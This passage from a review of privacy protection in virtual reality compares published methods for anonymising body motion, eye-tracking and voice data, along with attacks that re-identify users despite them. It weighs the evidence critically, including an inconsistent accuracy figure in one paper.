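DisentangledTMR hid identity better than MIRAGE, with an identification rate of 12.2% against 43.4%. Carr and colleagues weigh this against its lower rate of action recognition, 55.4% against 83.9%. But their table shows that existing software recognised 75.8% of the actions in DisentangledTMR's output. Retraining made action recognition worse, so a company would do better not to retrain its software.

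The attacker can also choose between recognisers trained on ordinary skeletons and retrained ones. Those trained on ordinary skeletons identified 22.1% of the people in DisentangledTMR's output, more than the retrained ones did. If the attacker and the legitimate user each choose the recogniser that works better for them, DisentangledTMR allows about 76% action recognition and 22% identification, while MIRAGE allows 84% action recognition and 43% identification. Some useful information is lost, but less than the retrained figures suggest.

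The stronger argument for MIRAGE is that it works live. DisentangledTMR needs a whole clip before it can alter the first frame, so it can't be used for a conversation in a virtual world, but it would suit a hospital or research group that wants to share finished recordings. PMR and DMR look like poor choices for either purpose, since DisentangledTMR outperformed both on every measure in the table.

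Existing software recognises only 37% of the actions in MIRAGE's output, so everyone who receives the data would have to retrain their software. Shrinking MIRAGE's corrections to 30% of their size raised recognition to 77.7%, but a retrained attacker could then identify 59.6% of people. Running MIRAGE for long periods also requires limiting how many past frames it uses. With a limit of 16 frames, a retrained attacker identified 46.9% of people, compared with 41.9% in the same test without a limit.

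All of these recordings came from Kinect cameras in controlled surroundings, not from headsets. The training and test clips differed by camera angle rather than by day. MIRAGE took about eight milliseconds per frame for short clips on a server's graphics processor, but whether it could run on a standalone headset is unknown.

### Pantomime: adding noise to the pose as a whole

To handle correlated joints, *Pantomime* adds noise to a description of the whole pose. Hanisch, Todt and Strufe (2026) reasoned that adding noise to each joint separately produces impossible bodies.

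Pantomime first fits a standard model of the human body to the recording, which separates the body's shape from the angles of its joints. It discards the shape, on the assumption that anyone who wants anonymity will choose an avatar that doesn't resemble them. A neural network called VPoser, trained on a large collection of human movement, then compresses each frame's joint angles into a short list of numbers. Similar poses have similar lists, and a small change to a list usually produces another pose a human body could adopt.

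If z is the list for the frame at time t, the altered list is

a(t) = z(t) + γ × p

Here p is a list of random numbers and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the noise. VPoser converts the altered list back into a pose. The random numbers stay the same throughout a recording. When the researchers drew new ones for every frame, the body visibly shook and identification was easier, because consecutive poses are so similar that most of the difference between them was noise.

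Hanisch and colleagues tested Pantomime on three collections of recordings. Their main results come from 50 people in tracking suits and the 57 walkers from the earlier gait study. Without protection, an attacker identified 83% of recordings in the first group and 96% in the second. With Pantomime, the attacker identified about 10%, even with a recogniser retrained on altered recordings.

The researchers increased the noise until they reached that 10% target, so the more informative result is how natural the movement looked at that level. They asked 224 people to rate short animations of moving dots on a five-point scale from very unnatural to very natural. With VPoser, the altered walks of the 57 people scored above "natural" on average, and the movements of the other group scored in the middle of the scale. Noise added directly to the joints made both look very unnatural at the same level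 of identification.

VPoser did not have the same advantage when the researchers used software to judge the results. Once they fitted the body model, actions remained about as recognisable with noise added to the joint positions as with noise added to VPoser's lists. The fitting itself also removes information. In the third collection, of 55 people, fitting and encoding with another movement model lowered identification from 26% to 11% before the researchers added any noise, and more than halved action recognition.

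The researchers then tried a stronger attack, which combined a second recogniser's predictions over all of a person's test recordings. This attack could identify everyone despite some versions of the protection that had been tuned to 20%. With the versions that used VPoser or the other movement model and had been tuned to 10%, identification rose only slightly. The figures for MIRAGE describe single clips, so an attacker who knew that several clips came from one person might do considerably better than 43.4%.

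Hanisch also found in the dissertation that no single recogniser did best against every kind of anonymisation. A low recognition rate from one recogniser is therefore weak evidence of protection. Pantomime's results come from tests with two recognisers.

Pantomime is still too slow to protect a live conversation. Fitting the body model to about an hour and a half of recordings took a week and a half on one graphics card, although then adding the noise took only 16 minutes. The recordings came from suits and cameras rather than headsets. Carr and colleagues did not test Pantomime or Deep Motion Masking alongside MIRAGE, so it is unclear which of the three hides identity best for a given loss of useful movement.

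## Gaze: identifying people from eye movements and altering the eye data

The protections described so far alter body motion but not eye movements, which many headsets also track. Someone looking around a scene holds their gaze almost still on one spot, usually for a few tenths of a second, and then jumps to another. Researchers call the still periods fixations and the jumps saccades. Software can separate the two by speed. *Do Two Eyes Identify Better than One?* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2026) counted any movement faster than 100 degrees a second as a saccade.

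People choose where to look but have little control over how their eyes move there. The muscles that turn the eyes and the brain signals that control them vary between people. Larger saccades reach higher top speeds, for example, but how sharply the speed rises with size depends on the person. Some people hold their fixations longer than others, and the time an eye takes to react to a new target changes with age. The eye drifts a little even during a fixation, and the two eyes often aim at slightly different points, by an amount that differs from person to person.

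The equipment also adds differences between sessions, because a headset that sits slightly lower than last time can shift every reading. Zhang and colleagues measured how consistent various features were between two sessions half an hour apart, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Features of a single eye's movement averaged 0.56, while the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight, which is sensitive to calibration and headset fit, averaged 0.30.

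### The GazeBaseVR recordings

Much of the research on gaze in headsets uses one collection from Texas State University. Lohr, Aziz and colleagues (2023), in *GazeBaseVR, a large-scale, longitudinal, binocular eye-tracking dataset collected in virtual reality*, describe 5,020 recordings of 407 students. A modified HTC Vive headset measured both eyes 250 times a second, a rate that researchers commonly consider necessary for measuring the top speed and duration of a saccade. In every session, each student did the same five tasks:

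- looking at a small ball as it moved nearer and farther away, which makes the eyes turn inwards and outwards
- following a dot that glided left and right
- watching a 38-second clip from an animated film
- reading part of a magazine article
- following a dot that jumped to random positions

The students rested their chins on a support, and the picture stayed fixed in front of them even if they moved their heads. This made the recordings cleaner than those from ordinary headset use.

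The researchers collected the data in three rounds over 26 months, with two sessions about 30 minutes apart in each round. The pandemic cut the second round short, so 322 of the 407 students attended only the first round and have two sessions each. The other 85 came back at least once.

### Eye Know You Too

*Eye Know You Too* (Lohr and Komogortsev, 2022), from the same university, describes the best-known network for recognising people by their gaze. The network was trained on GazeBase, an older laboratory collection in which a stationary tracker measured the left eye 1,000 times a second. The network receives five seconds of horizontal and vertical eye speeds. Using speeds removes any constant error in the measured position, such as one caused by poor calibration.

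The speeds pass through eight layers that detect patterns over time. Each layer receives the results of all the earlier ones, and the last can respond to patterns about a quarter of a second long. The network then averages the results over the five seconds and produces an embedding of 128 numbers. The network is small, with about 123,000 trainable parameters.

Lohr and Komogortsev trained four versions of the network on 263 people and joined their embeddings. They tested the combination on 59 other people, 58 of whom had usable recordings for the main test. From five seconds of reading, it matched 53 of the 58 (91.4%) to a recording made half an hour earlier. The EER was 3.66%. It rose to between 6% and 9% when the second recording came from a later round, up to 37 months after the first, so the eye movements changed somewhat but remained recognisable for years.

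Later papers, including *Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR* (Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), give the network's accuracy on VR gaze as 67.31%. That figure comes from a separate experiment in *Privacy-Preserving Gaze Data Streaming in Immersive Interactive Virtual Reality* (Wilson, Ibragimov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained the network on GazeBaseVR and tested it on 26 new people, who played a game in a Meta Quest Pro headset. The players had four 90-second rounds, and in each they assembled as many virtual sandwiches as they could. The researchers used one round as the gallery and another as the probe.

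The network identified 26.9% of the players from five seconds of gaze, 54.8% from a minute and 67.3% from the full 90 seconds. Guessing would be right 3.8% of the time. Accuracy was lower than in the laboratory test, even though the pool was less than half the size, which should have made the task easier. But the headset took only 72 samples a second, its gaze readings were wrong by 2.6 degrees on average, and the players moved freely. A version of the network trained on the laboratory recordings did about equally well, at 68.3%, so the choice of training data explains little of the drop.

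### A much higher figure from a simpler network

Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis (2026), in *Through the looking glass*, report identifying people from the GazeBaseVR film clip with 96.61% accuracy. They cut each 38-second recording into 200 equal parts and described each part by the average, spread and top speed of the eye movement, among other statistics, and by where the person was looking. A basic neural network with three small hidden layers then chose a name. The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

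| | Wilson and colleagues, using Eye Know You Too | Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.31% | 96.61% |
| Candidates | 26 | 407, according to the paper |
| Activity | Making sandwiches in a game | Watching a film clip |
| Head | Free to move | On a chin rest |
| Samples a second | 72 | 250 |
| Length of each probe | 90 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Network's training data | Other people | The candidates themselves |
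| Gallery and probe | Separate rounds of one game | Separate sessions, according to the paper |

Pool size can't explain the gap, because a larger pool should lower the score, as it did in Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev's 2024 gaze study of 9,202 people.

Several of the other differences favoured the second experiment. The tracker was faster, the head was still, and the network had trained on the same people it had to recognise. The film also helped, because everyone watched the same clip and the 200 parts stayed in order, so the network could learn where each person tended to look at each moment. Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis credit the uniform picture for much of the result. With the same method, accuracy was 72.1% for the jumping dot, 68.3% for the gliding dot, 57.4% for reading and 43.8% for the ball that moved nearer and farther away.

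The split between training and test recordings is a more serious problem. The paper reports training on the first two sessions of each of the 407 people and testing on the third, but 322 of those people have no third session. The reported accuracy of 96.61% doesn't fit one test recording per person either. In a single test of 407 recordings, 393 correct answers would give 96.56% and 394 would give 96.81%. No number of correct answers among the 85 people with a third session gives 96.61%. The paper also reports an average success rate per person of 96.96%, which would equal the overall accuracy if everyone had supplied one test recording.

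The test may have included only people who returned, at most 85 of them. Their third session would have shown the same clip as their first, because every round of the dataset used the same two clips. Or the researchers may have divided the recordings differently, which could have put data from one visit in both training and testing. Either would make the task easier than it appears in the paper.

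Zhang and colleagues provide a useful check because they used GazeBaseVR and described their split clearly. They drew the gallery from 76 people's first session and the probes from their second, half an hour later. Their best system used features of both eyes and identified the right person 29.5% of the time, compared with 21.3% using one eye and 1.3% by chance. In a separate test with one task at a time, a related system averaged 17.9% when the gallery and probe came from the same task and 6.1% when they came from different tasks. Among the 85 people who returned, its accuracy fell from 25.9% within the first visit to about 14% months or years later.

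These systems used summary statistics and were probably weaker than Eye Know You Too, which identified 55% of people from a minute of GazeBaseVR data in Wilson and colleagues' tests. Even so, no other result on these recordings is close to 96.61%. That figure is poor evidence that an attacker could pick one person out of 407 on a later day. The accuracy of 67% among 26 people is a more realistic guide to how well a game could be used to identify players in 90 seconds, although that test did not cover later days either.

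### Four simple ways to alter gaze

If a platform withholds gaze data, programs can't use it for pointing or for drawing detail where the wearer looks. Wilson and colleagues tested four ways to alter the data on the headset before a program receives it. Let x(t) be the horizontal gaze angle in frame t, with frames numbered from zero. The same operations apply to the vertical angle.

- **Gaussian noise** adds a new random number n(t) to each frame: x′(t) = x(t) + n(t). The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation σ sets the strength.
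- **Temporal downsampling** keeps one frame in every K and repeats it until the next: x′(t) = x(K × ⌊t/K⌋), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
- **Spatial downsampling** rounds each angle to the nearest multiple of δ: x′(t) = δ × round(x(t)/δ).
- **Smoothing** averages the current frame with the previous B frames and gives recent ones more weight. With B = 2, x′(t) = [3x(t) + 2x(t−1) + x(t−2)] / 6.

Suppose someone looks at a point two degrees right of centre and then makes a saccade to a point ten degrees right. The table shows eight frames, with σ = 1 degree, K = 3, δ = 3 degrees and B = 2. The smoothing uses a gaze position of 2.0 degrees for the frames before the first.

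| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Temporal downsampling | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Spatial downsampling | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Smoothing | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

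Adding noise hides the small movements within each fixation, and rounding removes them. Smoothing mainly changes the saccade. It shrinks the largest step between frames from 4.5 to 3.2 degrees, so at 72 frames a second the apparent top speed falls from 324 to about 230 degrees a second.

In the sandwich game, strong noise and strong smoothing each lowered identification from 67.3% to 14.1%, and strong rounding lowered it to 21.8%. The attacker compared altered gaze data with unaltered reference data from known players. Temporal downsampling protected the players only at strengths that made the data useless, which Wilson and colleagues think is because it leaves the remaining values unaltered.

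Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis recommend reducing gaze data to between 30 and 60 samples a second because, they argue, this removes the fast detail of saccades. Lohr and Komogortsev had already tested similar rates, retraining their networks for each one as an adaptive attacker would. With five seconds of gaze, the equal error rate (EER) rose from 3.7% at 1,000 samples a second to 15.5% at 50 and 23.4% at about 31. With a minute of gaze, however, it was only 3.4% at 50 samples a second and 5.1% at 31, so a lower sampling rate mostly means that an attacker has to record gaze for longer.

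### What users could tolerate

Wilson and colleagues had 18 people play a gaze-controlled shooting game to find out how the alterations felt. Enemies approached from different directions, mixed with friendly figures, and a visible cursor showed the altered gaze direction. In one version, players destroyed an enemy by keeping their gaze on it for half a second. In the other, they looked at the enemy and pinched two fingers. Everyone played with unaltered gaze and with weak and strong versions of noise and rounding, and some also played with weak and strong smoothing. Each time, the players rated how usable the controls were. The researchers left out temporal downsampling because it had failed to hide identity.

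Gaussian noise was the worst for players. With gaze alone, noise and rounding both lowered usability ratings significantly, even at the weak setting, and players destroyed fewer enemies at the strong settings. When players could also pinch, their usability ratings fell significantly only at the strong settings. Smoothing caused no statistically significant loss in either version. Weak smoothing scored slightly better than unaltered gaze, perhaps because it removed some of the tracker's jitter, but the difference could have been chance.

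The rules of the game help explain these results. The gaze had to stay on the target for half a second, which is 36 frames at 72 frames a second. If noise left the gaze on target in each frame with a probability of 99%, independently of the other frames, all 36 would succeed about 70% of the time. At 95% per frame, they would succeed only 16% of the time. A pinch needs only one frame on target. Rounding keeps the cursor steady but can hold it off target for as long as the person looks there, as in the example above, where it stops a degree short. Smoothing delays the cursor for a few frames after each saccade and then lets it settle in the right place.

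Before anyone played the game, the researchers checked, frame by frame, how often the altered gaze still fell on the same object as the original. Smoothing scored lowest of the three methods because the smoothed gaze is wrong during and just after every saccade. But players apparently minded its short delay less than a shaking or misplaced cursor.

The evidence for smoothing is thin, however. Only eight people tried it, because the researchers added it after ten others had taken part. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate loss of usability.

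### How an attacker can undo the changes

Wilson and colleagues then tried three stronger attacks on the sandwich recordings. The first passed the altered gaze through a standard noise filter and required no knowledge of the protection. The second used a neural network trained on pairs of altered and unaltered recordings to restore the original. An attacker could collect such pairs by asking volunteers to do the same tasks in both an old headset that releases raw gaze and a new one that protects it. In the third, the attacker knew the mechanism and also applied it to the gallery.

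| Protection | Ordinary attack | Noise filter | Trained reversal | Same change to the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | – | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 14.1% | 63.1% | 68.4% | 64.7% |
| Spatial downsampling | 21.8% | 21.8% | 61.5% | 58.3% |
| Smoothing | 14.1% | 14.1% | 69.5% | 55.1% |

An off-the-shelf filter removed nearly all the privacy benefit of adding Gaussian noise to gaze data. A filter can separate the noise from the eye movement because only the noise changes independently in every frame. Averaging countered frame-by-frame noise in the Beat Saber recordings in much the same way.

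Smoothing withstood the filter but failed completely against the trained network. It contains no randomness, and an attacker who knows the weights can calculate the original exactly. In the example, frame 3 has a smoothed value of about 4.28. If the attacker already knows that frames 1 and 2 were 2.2 and 2.0, the original is

x(3) = [6 × 4.28 − 2 × 2.0 − 2.2] / 3 ≈ 6.5

The attacker can then use this value to recover frame 4, and so on. Rounding destroys some information, but the trained network still identified 61.5% of the players.

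Wilson and colleagues describe these attacks as simple demonstrations, so a determined attacker might do better. They suggest, but did not test, adding randomness to the smoothing weights, combining smoothing with rounding, or switching between mechanisms every minute or two. As tested, all three protections would stop a program that only compared gaze with an ordinary gallery, but they would not stop a company that studied how the headset altered its data.

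### Differential privacy and its delay

Kaleido, a system from 2021, adds noise to live gaze positions and adjusts the noise to the objects the person can see on the screen. It guarantees a form of the differential privacy described earlier, limited to a window of w gaze positions. Within that window, positions up to a distance r apart are hard to tell from one another. A program may still learn which large button someone is looking at, but it can't be sure of the exact point.

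Kaleido's privacy guarantee covers where a person looked, but how their eyes moved may also identify them. David-John, Butler and Jain point out in *Privacy-preserving datasets of eye-tracking samples with applications in XR* that nobody can calculate the risk of re-identification from Kaleido's ε. The evidence that Kaleido hides identity therefore comes from tests, as it does for the simpler methods. In a comparison by Wilson and colleagues, Kaleido reduced the identification rate from about 84% to about 8% for gaze recorded by webcam, and from 28% to 6% for a collection of VR recordings.

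Sources disagree about how much delay Kaleido adds. Wilson and colleagues put it at eight milliseconds. *Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR*, which shares some researchers with that paper, reports that Kaleido has to search the picture for objects every 2.3 seconds and that each search adds 80 milliseconds. Both papers describe Kaleido as unsuitable for headsets, because a total delay of more than 15 to 20 milliseconds between a movement and the updated picture can cause nausea. Eight milliseconds is about half of that limit and 80 milliseconds is several times the limit, though a faster method of finding objects might reduce the longer delay.

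Researchers had tried differential privacy on gaze before Kaleido. Steil and Huang (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, recorded 20 people reading in a headset. They report that adding noise to the gaze data prevented re-identification but still let software tell what type of document a person was reading.

Adding noise to only some features can preserve more useful information. *PrivateXR* (Kundu, Ahmed and Hoque, 2025) does this for programs that use eye and other sensor data to predict motion sickness, emotion or activity. It measures how much each feature influences the program's prediction, then adds noise to the most influential quarter. For motion sickness, this cut re-identification by up to 39%, and the predictions remained up to 97% accurate. The method also ran up to twice as fast as adding noise to every feature.

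But the method chooses features by their value to the program, and those aren't necessarily the ones that reveal identity. A feature that is unrelated to motion sickness might still distinguish one person from another, and this method would leave it unchanged. An attacker who knew which quarter of the features was noisy could train on the rest.

### Protecting collections of gaze recordings

A research group that wants to publish gaze recordings has more options, because it can alter many people's data together. David-John and colleagues adapted two existing definitions of privacy for this purpose. One of them, k-anonymity, requires that an attacker can link a released record to the right person with a probability of at most 1/k. A simple way to achieve this is to put people in groups of k and replace each person's data with the group's average. If three people's average fixations last 210,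 250 and 290 milliseconds, the published value for all three is 250. An attacker who knows that Ana's is 210 can find her group but can't tell which of the three records is hers.

Every part of the record must be k-anonymous. David-John and colleagues showed this with a combined dataset of 24 people that included their ages and genders. When they made only age and gender k-anonymous, an attacker who also used gaze still identified people more than 80% of the time, whatever the value of k. When they made the gaze features k-anonymous as well, the attacker's success rate fell below 1/k.

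Averaging works for summary figures such as the length of a fixation, but it would ruin a frame-by-frame recording because people look at different places at different times. The researchers therefore built statistical models that generate the gaze positions within a fixation or a saccade. They applied the grouping to the models' parameters and published the resulting artificial gaze data.

Plausible deniability also relies on artificial data but doesn't require duplicates. A generator M produces an artificial record y from one person's real record. The researchers may publish y only if at least k real records could have produced it with similar probability. For any two of those records, d₁ and d₂, the condition is

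1/γ ≤ Pr[y = M(d₁)] / Pr[y = M(d₂)] ≤ γ

Here γ (gamma) is at least 1, and values closer to 1 give more privacy. Suppose k = 3 and γ = 2, and the generator produces an artificial saccade from Ana's data with a probability of 1.0%. If the probability is 0.7% from Ben's data and 0.6% from Cem's, the largest ratio is about 1.7, and the researchers can publish the saccade. If Cem's probability were 0.1% and nobody else's were similar to Ana's and Ben's, the saccade would be too easy to trace to Ana or Ben, and the researchers would have to discard it.

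In the VR collection on which Kaleido reduced identification from 28% to 6%, k-anonymity reduced it to 7.5% and plausible deniability to 14.2%. The attacker had unaltered gaze data from the target and trained on the altered collection, so these figures account for an attacker who knew about the protection. The best method depends on how people will use the data. David-John and colleagues found that k-anonymity was best for training software to predict where someone will look next, while plausible deniability and Kaleido were practical compromises for recognising what someone is doing.

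The 1/k bound holds for the features the researchers protected. They acknowledge that nobody publishing frame-by-frame gaze can know which features a future attacker will compute from it. Neither method can protect a single user's live stream.

### Eye cameras without lenses

These methods all alter the gaze data after the headset has photographed the eyes. Some engineers propose changing the camera instead. A lensless camera replaces the lens with a thin patterned layer that spreads light from each point of the scene across the sensor. It can be smaller than an ordinary camera. Its raw image looks like a blur, but software can still work out the gaze direction from it, so some people believe such cameras protect privacy.

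Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, tested that idea by simulating a lensless camera with ordinary eye images of 36 people. They trained a small neural network on 75 images of each person and tested it on 25 more. It correctly identified the person in 97.7% of the ordinary images and 96.7% of the blurred ones, compared with 2.8% by chance. The blur had the same pattern in every image, so it rearranged the information in a consistent way that a network could learn. A camera with a secret or changing pattern might offer more protection, but the researchers did not test this.

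Much of the network's accuracy may have come from the way the headset sat on each face and how the light fell, rather than from the eyes themselves. Vimalkanth and Mitra reduced each ordinary image to six numbers describing its position, brightness and contrast, and these alone identified people 95.5% of the time. Adjusting the blurred images to remove the simple effects of those six numbers lowered accuracy only to 95.1%, so the images still contained other clues. All the images of a person came from one session, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could recognise that person after they took the headset off and put it back on.

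The researchers also tried to identify people from the gaze direction that the software calculated from the blurred images. A single direction was enough 72.6% of the time. One direction can hardly show how someone's eyes move, so this result probably reflects where each person happened to look during the session. Rounding the direction to one of 128 cells, a coarse form of spatial downsampling, lowered identification to 38.1% and raised the average gaze error only from 7.1 to 7.4 degrees. But the part that rounding removed was enough by itself to identify people 62.1% of the time, so a headset that stored it for calibration would still hold identifying data.

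## Voice: how well anonymised speech resists identification

Hiding a user's gaze and movements does little to protect their identity if their voice is recognisable. Friends can recognise it by ear, and software can recognise even speakers who were not in its training data. Nearly all the research on anonymising speech uses ordinary recordings, such as audiobooks, rather than speech from headset microphones.

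### How software recognises a speaker

The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a series of public voice anonymisation competitions that began in 2020. Its 2024 edition used a neural network called ECAPA-TDNN as the standard recogniser. The software first cuts a recording into very short slices and measures the energy of each in different frequency bands. These measurements reflect the pitch of the voice and the resonances of the throat and mouth. The network then looks for patterns across neighbouring slices and combines them over the whole recording into an embedding.

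During training, the network learns to identify the speakers in a large collection of recordings. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* that an attacker then ignores the speaker names and takes the embedding from the network's last hidden layer. The attacker can compare the embeddings of two new recordings by cosine similarity, as with motion and gaze.

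*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2024 competition. Its recogniser was trained on recordings of 921 people reading audiobooks aloud. For each person in the gallery, it averaged the embeddings of about 15 recordings, then compared the average with a single new recording. On unprotected speech, the equal error rate (EER) was 4.6%. It was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men, but the gallery had only 29 people, so this difference may not hold more widely.

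### Voice chat and people who hide their voices

Anyone within earshot of an avatar in a social virtual world can record the user's voice with ordinary software, without access to telemetry. Someone who returns with a new avatar and username still has the same voice, and a recording of them from a public video or work call could serve as the reference for identifying them.

Some users have strong reasons to disguise their voices. *Springboard, Roadblock or "Crutch"?* (Povinelli and Zhao, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 transgender and gender-nonconforming users of social VR. For these users, a voice that didn't match the avatar often led to misgendering and harassment, and voice changers reduced the harassment. However, a voice changer that convinces listeners may still leave enough information for software to identify the speaker.

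The risk of re-identification depends partly on how many people the attacker has to consider. In *Risk of re-identification for shared clinical speech recordings*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2022) tested whether a speaker-recognition system could identify the speakers in recordings that medical researchers might share. More than 85% of the system's claimed matches were right when it made fewer than a million comparisons, but fewer than half were right beyond three million. Checking 1,000 unknown recordings against 1,000 known people takes a million comparisons. Recordings of a single held vowel were harder to identify than connected speech.

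The researchers concluded that the risk in practice appeared low. That conclusion is less reassuring for someone in a virtual world, where listeners may suspect that the speaker is one of 20 acquaintances. Speaker recognition has also improved since 2022, and a conversation can supply far more speech than a short clinical task.

### Replacing the voice

Simple voice changers alter the sound directly. One, a baseline system that the VoicePrivacy organisers supply for comparison, shifts the voice's resonances by a random amount. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues report in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* that this raised the EER only from 3.9% to 4.7%, so it gave almost no protection against an attacker who had trained on altered speech.

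Stronger systems rebuild the speech in another voice. The baseline known as B3 does this in three steps:

1. It extracts the sequence of speech sounds, along with the pitch, loudness and duration of each sound and an embedding of the speaker's voice.
2. It replaces the embedding with an artificial one that must differ from the original by a set amount. It also multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4, so a sound at 200 hertz could end up anywhere from 120 to 280.
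3. A speech synthesiser combines the sounds, their original durations, the altered pitch and loudness, and the artificial embedding into a new recording.

The first step is difficult because the same sound wave carries both the words and the voice. B5, another baseline, describes each moment of speech as a list of numbers and replaces the list with the nearest entry in a limited dictionary. Two people's slightly different "ah" sounds may get the same entry, which removes some of the difference between their voices. B5 then adds the original pitch and synthesises the speech in the voice of one of 247 real people. B4, the third main baseline, turns the content into a sequence of codes. A language model then predicts the codes for the same content in another voice, much as a text model predicts the next word.

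The most thorough method is to transcribe the speech and have a synthesiser read out the text. One team in the 2024 competition did this and reached an EER of 49.5%, almost the same as guessing. Speech-recognition software still got more than 96% of the words right. But the synthesiser had no information about how the person had spoken, so much of the emotion was lost. Software that distinguishes four emotions was right only 31% of the time, compared with 71% for the original recordings and 25% by chance. In a social virtual world, a system like this would read out a joke and an angry remark in the same neutral tone.

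Six of the 36 systems in that competition reached an EER of at least 40%. The tests measured privacy using audiobook recordings and emotion using speech from ten actors. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the tests leave out spontaneous speech, background noise, compressed audio and people talking over one another, all of which are normal in voice chat.

The competition's rules also required each recording to be anonymised independently of the others, usually with a different replacement voice. A person in a conversation can't change voice with every sentence, so a headset would have to keep one replacement voice for the whole session, as Deep Motion Masking keeps one style of movement. The competition did not test a fixed replacement voice.

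### The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge

In the 2024 competition, the teams that built the anonymisers trained a standard recogniser on their own output. This recogniser was an adaptive attacker, but nobody had tried very hard to make it a good one. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a second competition in which teams tried to break seven of the anonymisers: the baselines B3, B4 and B5 and four of the strongest entries from 2024.

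The attackers received anonymised training speech from 921 people, original and anonymised recordings of the people in the gallery, and a description of each anonymiser. They could also run the code of the three baseline anonymisers. For each of 21,650 pairs of an anonymised recording and a person, they had to score how likely the recording was to have come from that person. Only 997 pairs were true matches. The baseline attacker was an ECAPA-TDNN model trained on the anonymised speech.

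Eleven teams submitted 55 sets of results. One team had the best attack on six of the seven anonymisers. It took a recogniser already trained on a large amount of ordinary speech and adapted it to the anonymised speech by training a small number of additional parameters. The recogniser had already learned how people's voices differ, so it only had to learn which differences survived anonymisation. The best attack on the seventh anonymiser used ECAPA-TDNN, trained on a mixture of datasets, and compared the embeddings with a statistical model fitted to anonymised speech.

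For each anonymiser, the best attack reduced the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative drop of 25% to 44%. A drop of that size would take an EER of 40% down to between 22% and 30%. The organisers reported that the best anonymisers still kept the EER above 25%. Their later review of the 2024 competition is inconsistent, giving the four strong entries EERs above 20% in the discussion but below 20% in the conclusion. By any of these figures, the earlier tests had greatly overstated the protection.

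The standard attacker for the 2026 competition is even stronger. Its recogniser learns first from 94,000 hours of ordinary speech and about 9,000 hours of speech that software has converted to other voices, then from the output of the anonymiser under attack. Miao and colleagues report EERs of 16.9% for B3, 14.3% for B4 and 21.3% for B5. B5 scored 34% in 2024, but the two B5 figures aren't directly comparable because the new test also pairs women with men, who are easier to tell apart.

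### What the lower error rate means for a speaker

Suppose an attacker thinks that an anonymised voice belongs to one of 20 acquaintances. The attacker sets the recogniser to the threshold where both kinds of error equal the EER:

| | EER of 40% | EER of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the right person is accepted | 60% | 75% |
| Average number of the other 19 accepted | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| A 50% suspicion of one person after one match | 60% | 75% |
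| Chance that most of 15 recordings point to the right decision | 79% | 98% |

At an EER of 40%, a single sentence gives the attacker little evidence of who is speaking. At 25%, it still can't identify one person among 20, but it can turn a 50-50 guess into a fairly strong suspicion. The last row assumes that errors in different recordings are independent, which is probably wrong because an anonymiser may distort someone's speech in the same way each time. Even so, the row shows why an EER for one short recording can be misleading when the attacker can listen for an hour.

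Dufour and colleagues measured the effect of having more speech. They used Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read into their own microphones, and anonymised it with B3 and B5. The probes came from 4,949 of the 22,024 people in the largest gallery. For each of these people, the researchers ran 55 searches with galleries of 11 sizes, the smallest containing 21 people. A search succeeded if the right person was the closest match.

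Most people were almost never found from one anonymised sentence. With five sentences, most were found in all 55 searches, including those among all 22,024 candidates, so a larger pool of candidates didn't protect them. Five sentences amount to roughly 25 seconds of speech, since the recordings average about five seconds.

The volunteers' equipment may have made the task easier, because reading every sentence into the same microphone in the same room could leave a consistent trace in the anonymised speech. But a headset user would often speak under the same conditions, and the result is strong evidence against judging an anonymiser one sentence at a time.

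### Rhythm, accent and wording

Replacing the sound of a voice leaves other habits in place. B3 keeps the original duration of every speech sound, and Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, tested whether these durations identify the speaker. They gave a network only the sequence of sounds in each recording and how long each sound lasted, with no information about pitch or resonance. The network had learned from 2,338 speakers' ordinary recordings and had never encountered anonymised speech. For comparison, the researchers trained a second network on the full sound of anonymised recordings. The table gives the EERs, with the same number of recordings on each side of the comparison:

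| Recordings on each side | Durations, original speech | Durations, anonymised speech | Full sound, anonymised speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 2.0% |

With eight recordings (a minute or two of reading), the durations alone identified speakers almost as well as the full sound. An attacker could use the same network, without retraining, against any anonymiser that keeps the original timing.

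But the network also received the identity of every sound and so, in effect, the text. The researchers supplied exact transcripts, and people in an audiobook collection often read several passages from one book, so recurring names and phrases could have helped the network identify them. A simpler test compared only the average duration of each sound, which reveals much less about the text, and its EER with eight anonymised recordings was 25.9%. Rhythm certainly helps to identify people, but names and phrases repeated within a book may partly explain the figure of 3.9%.

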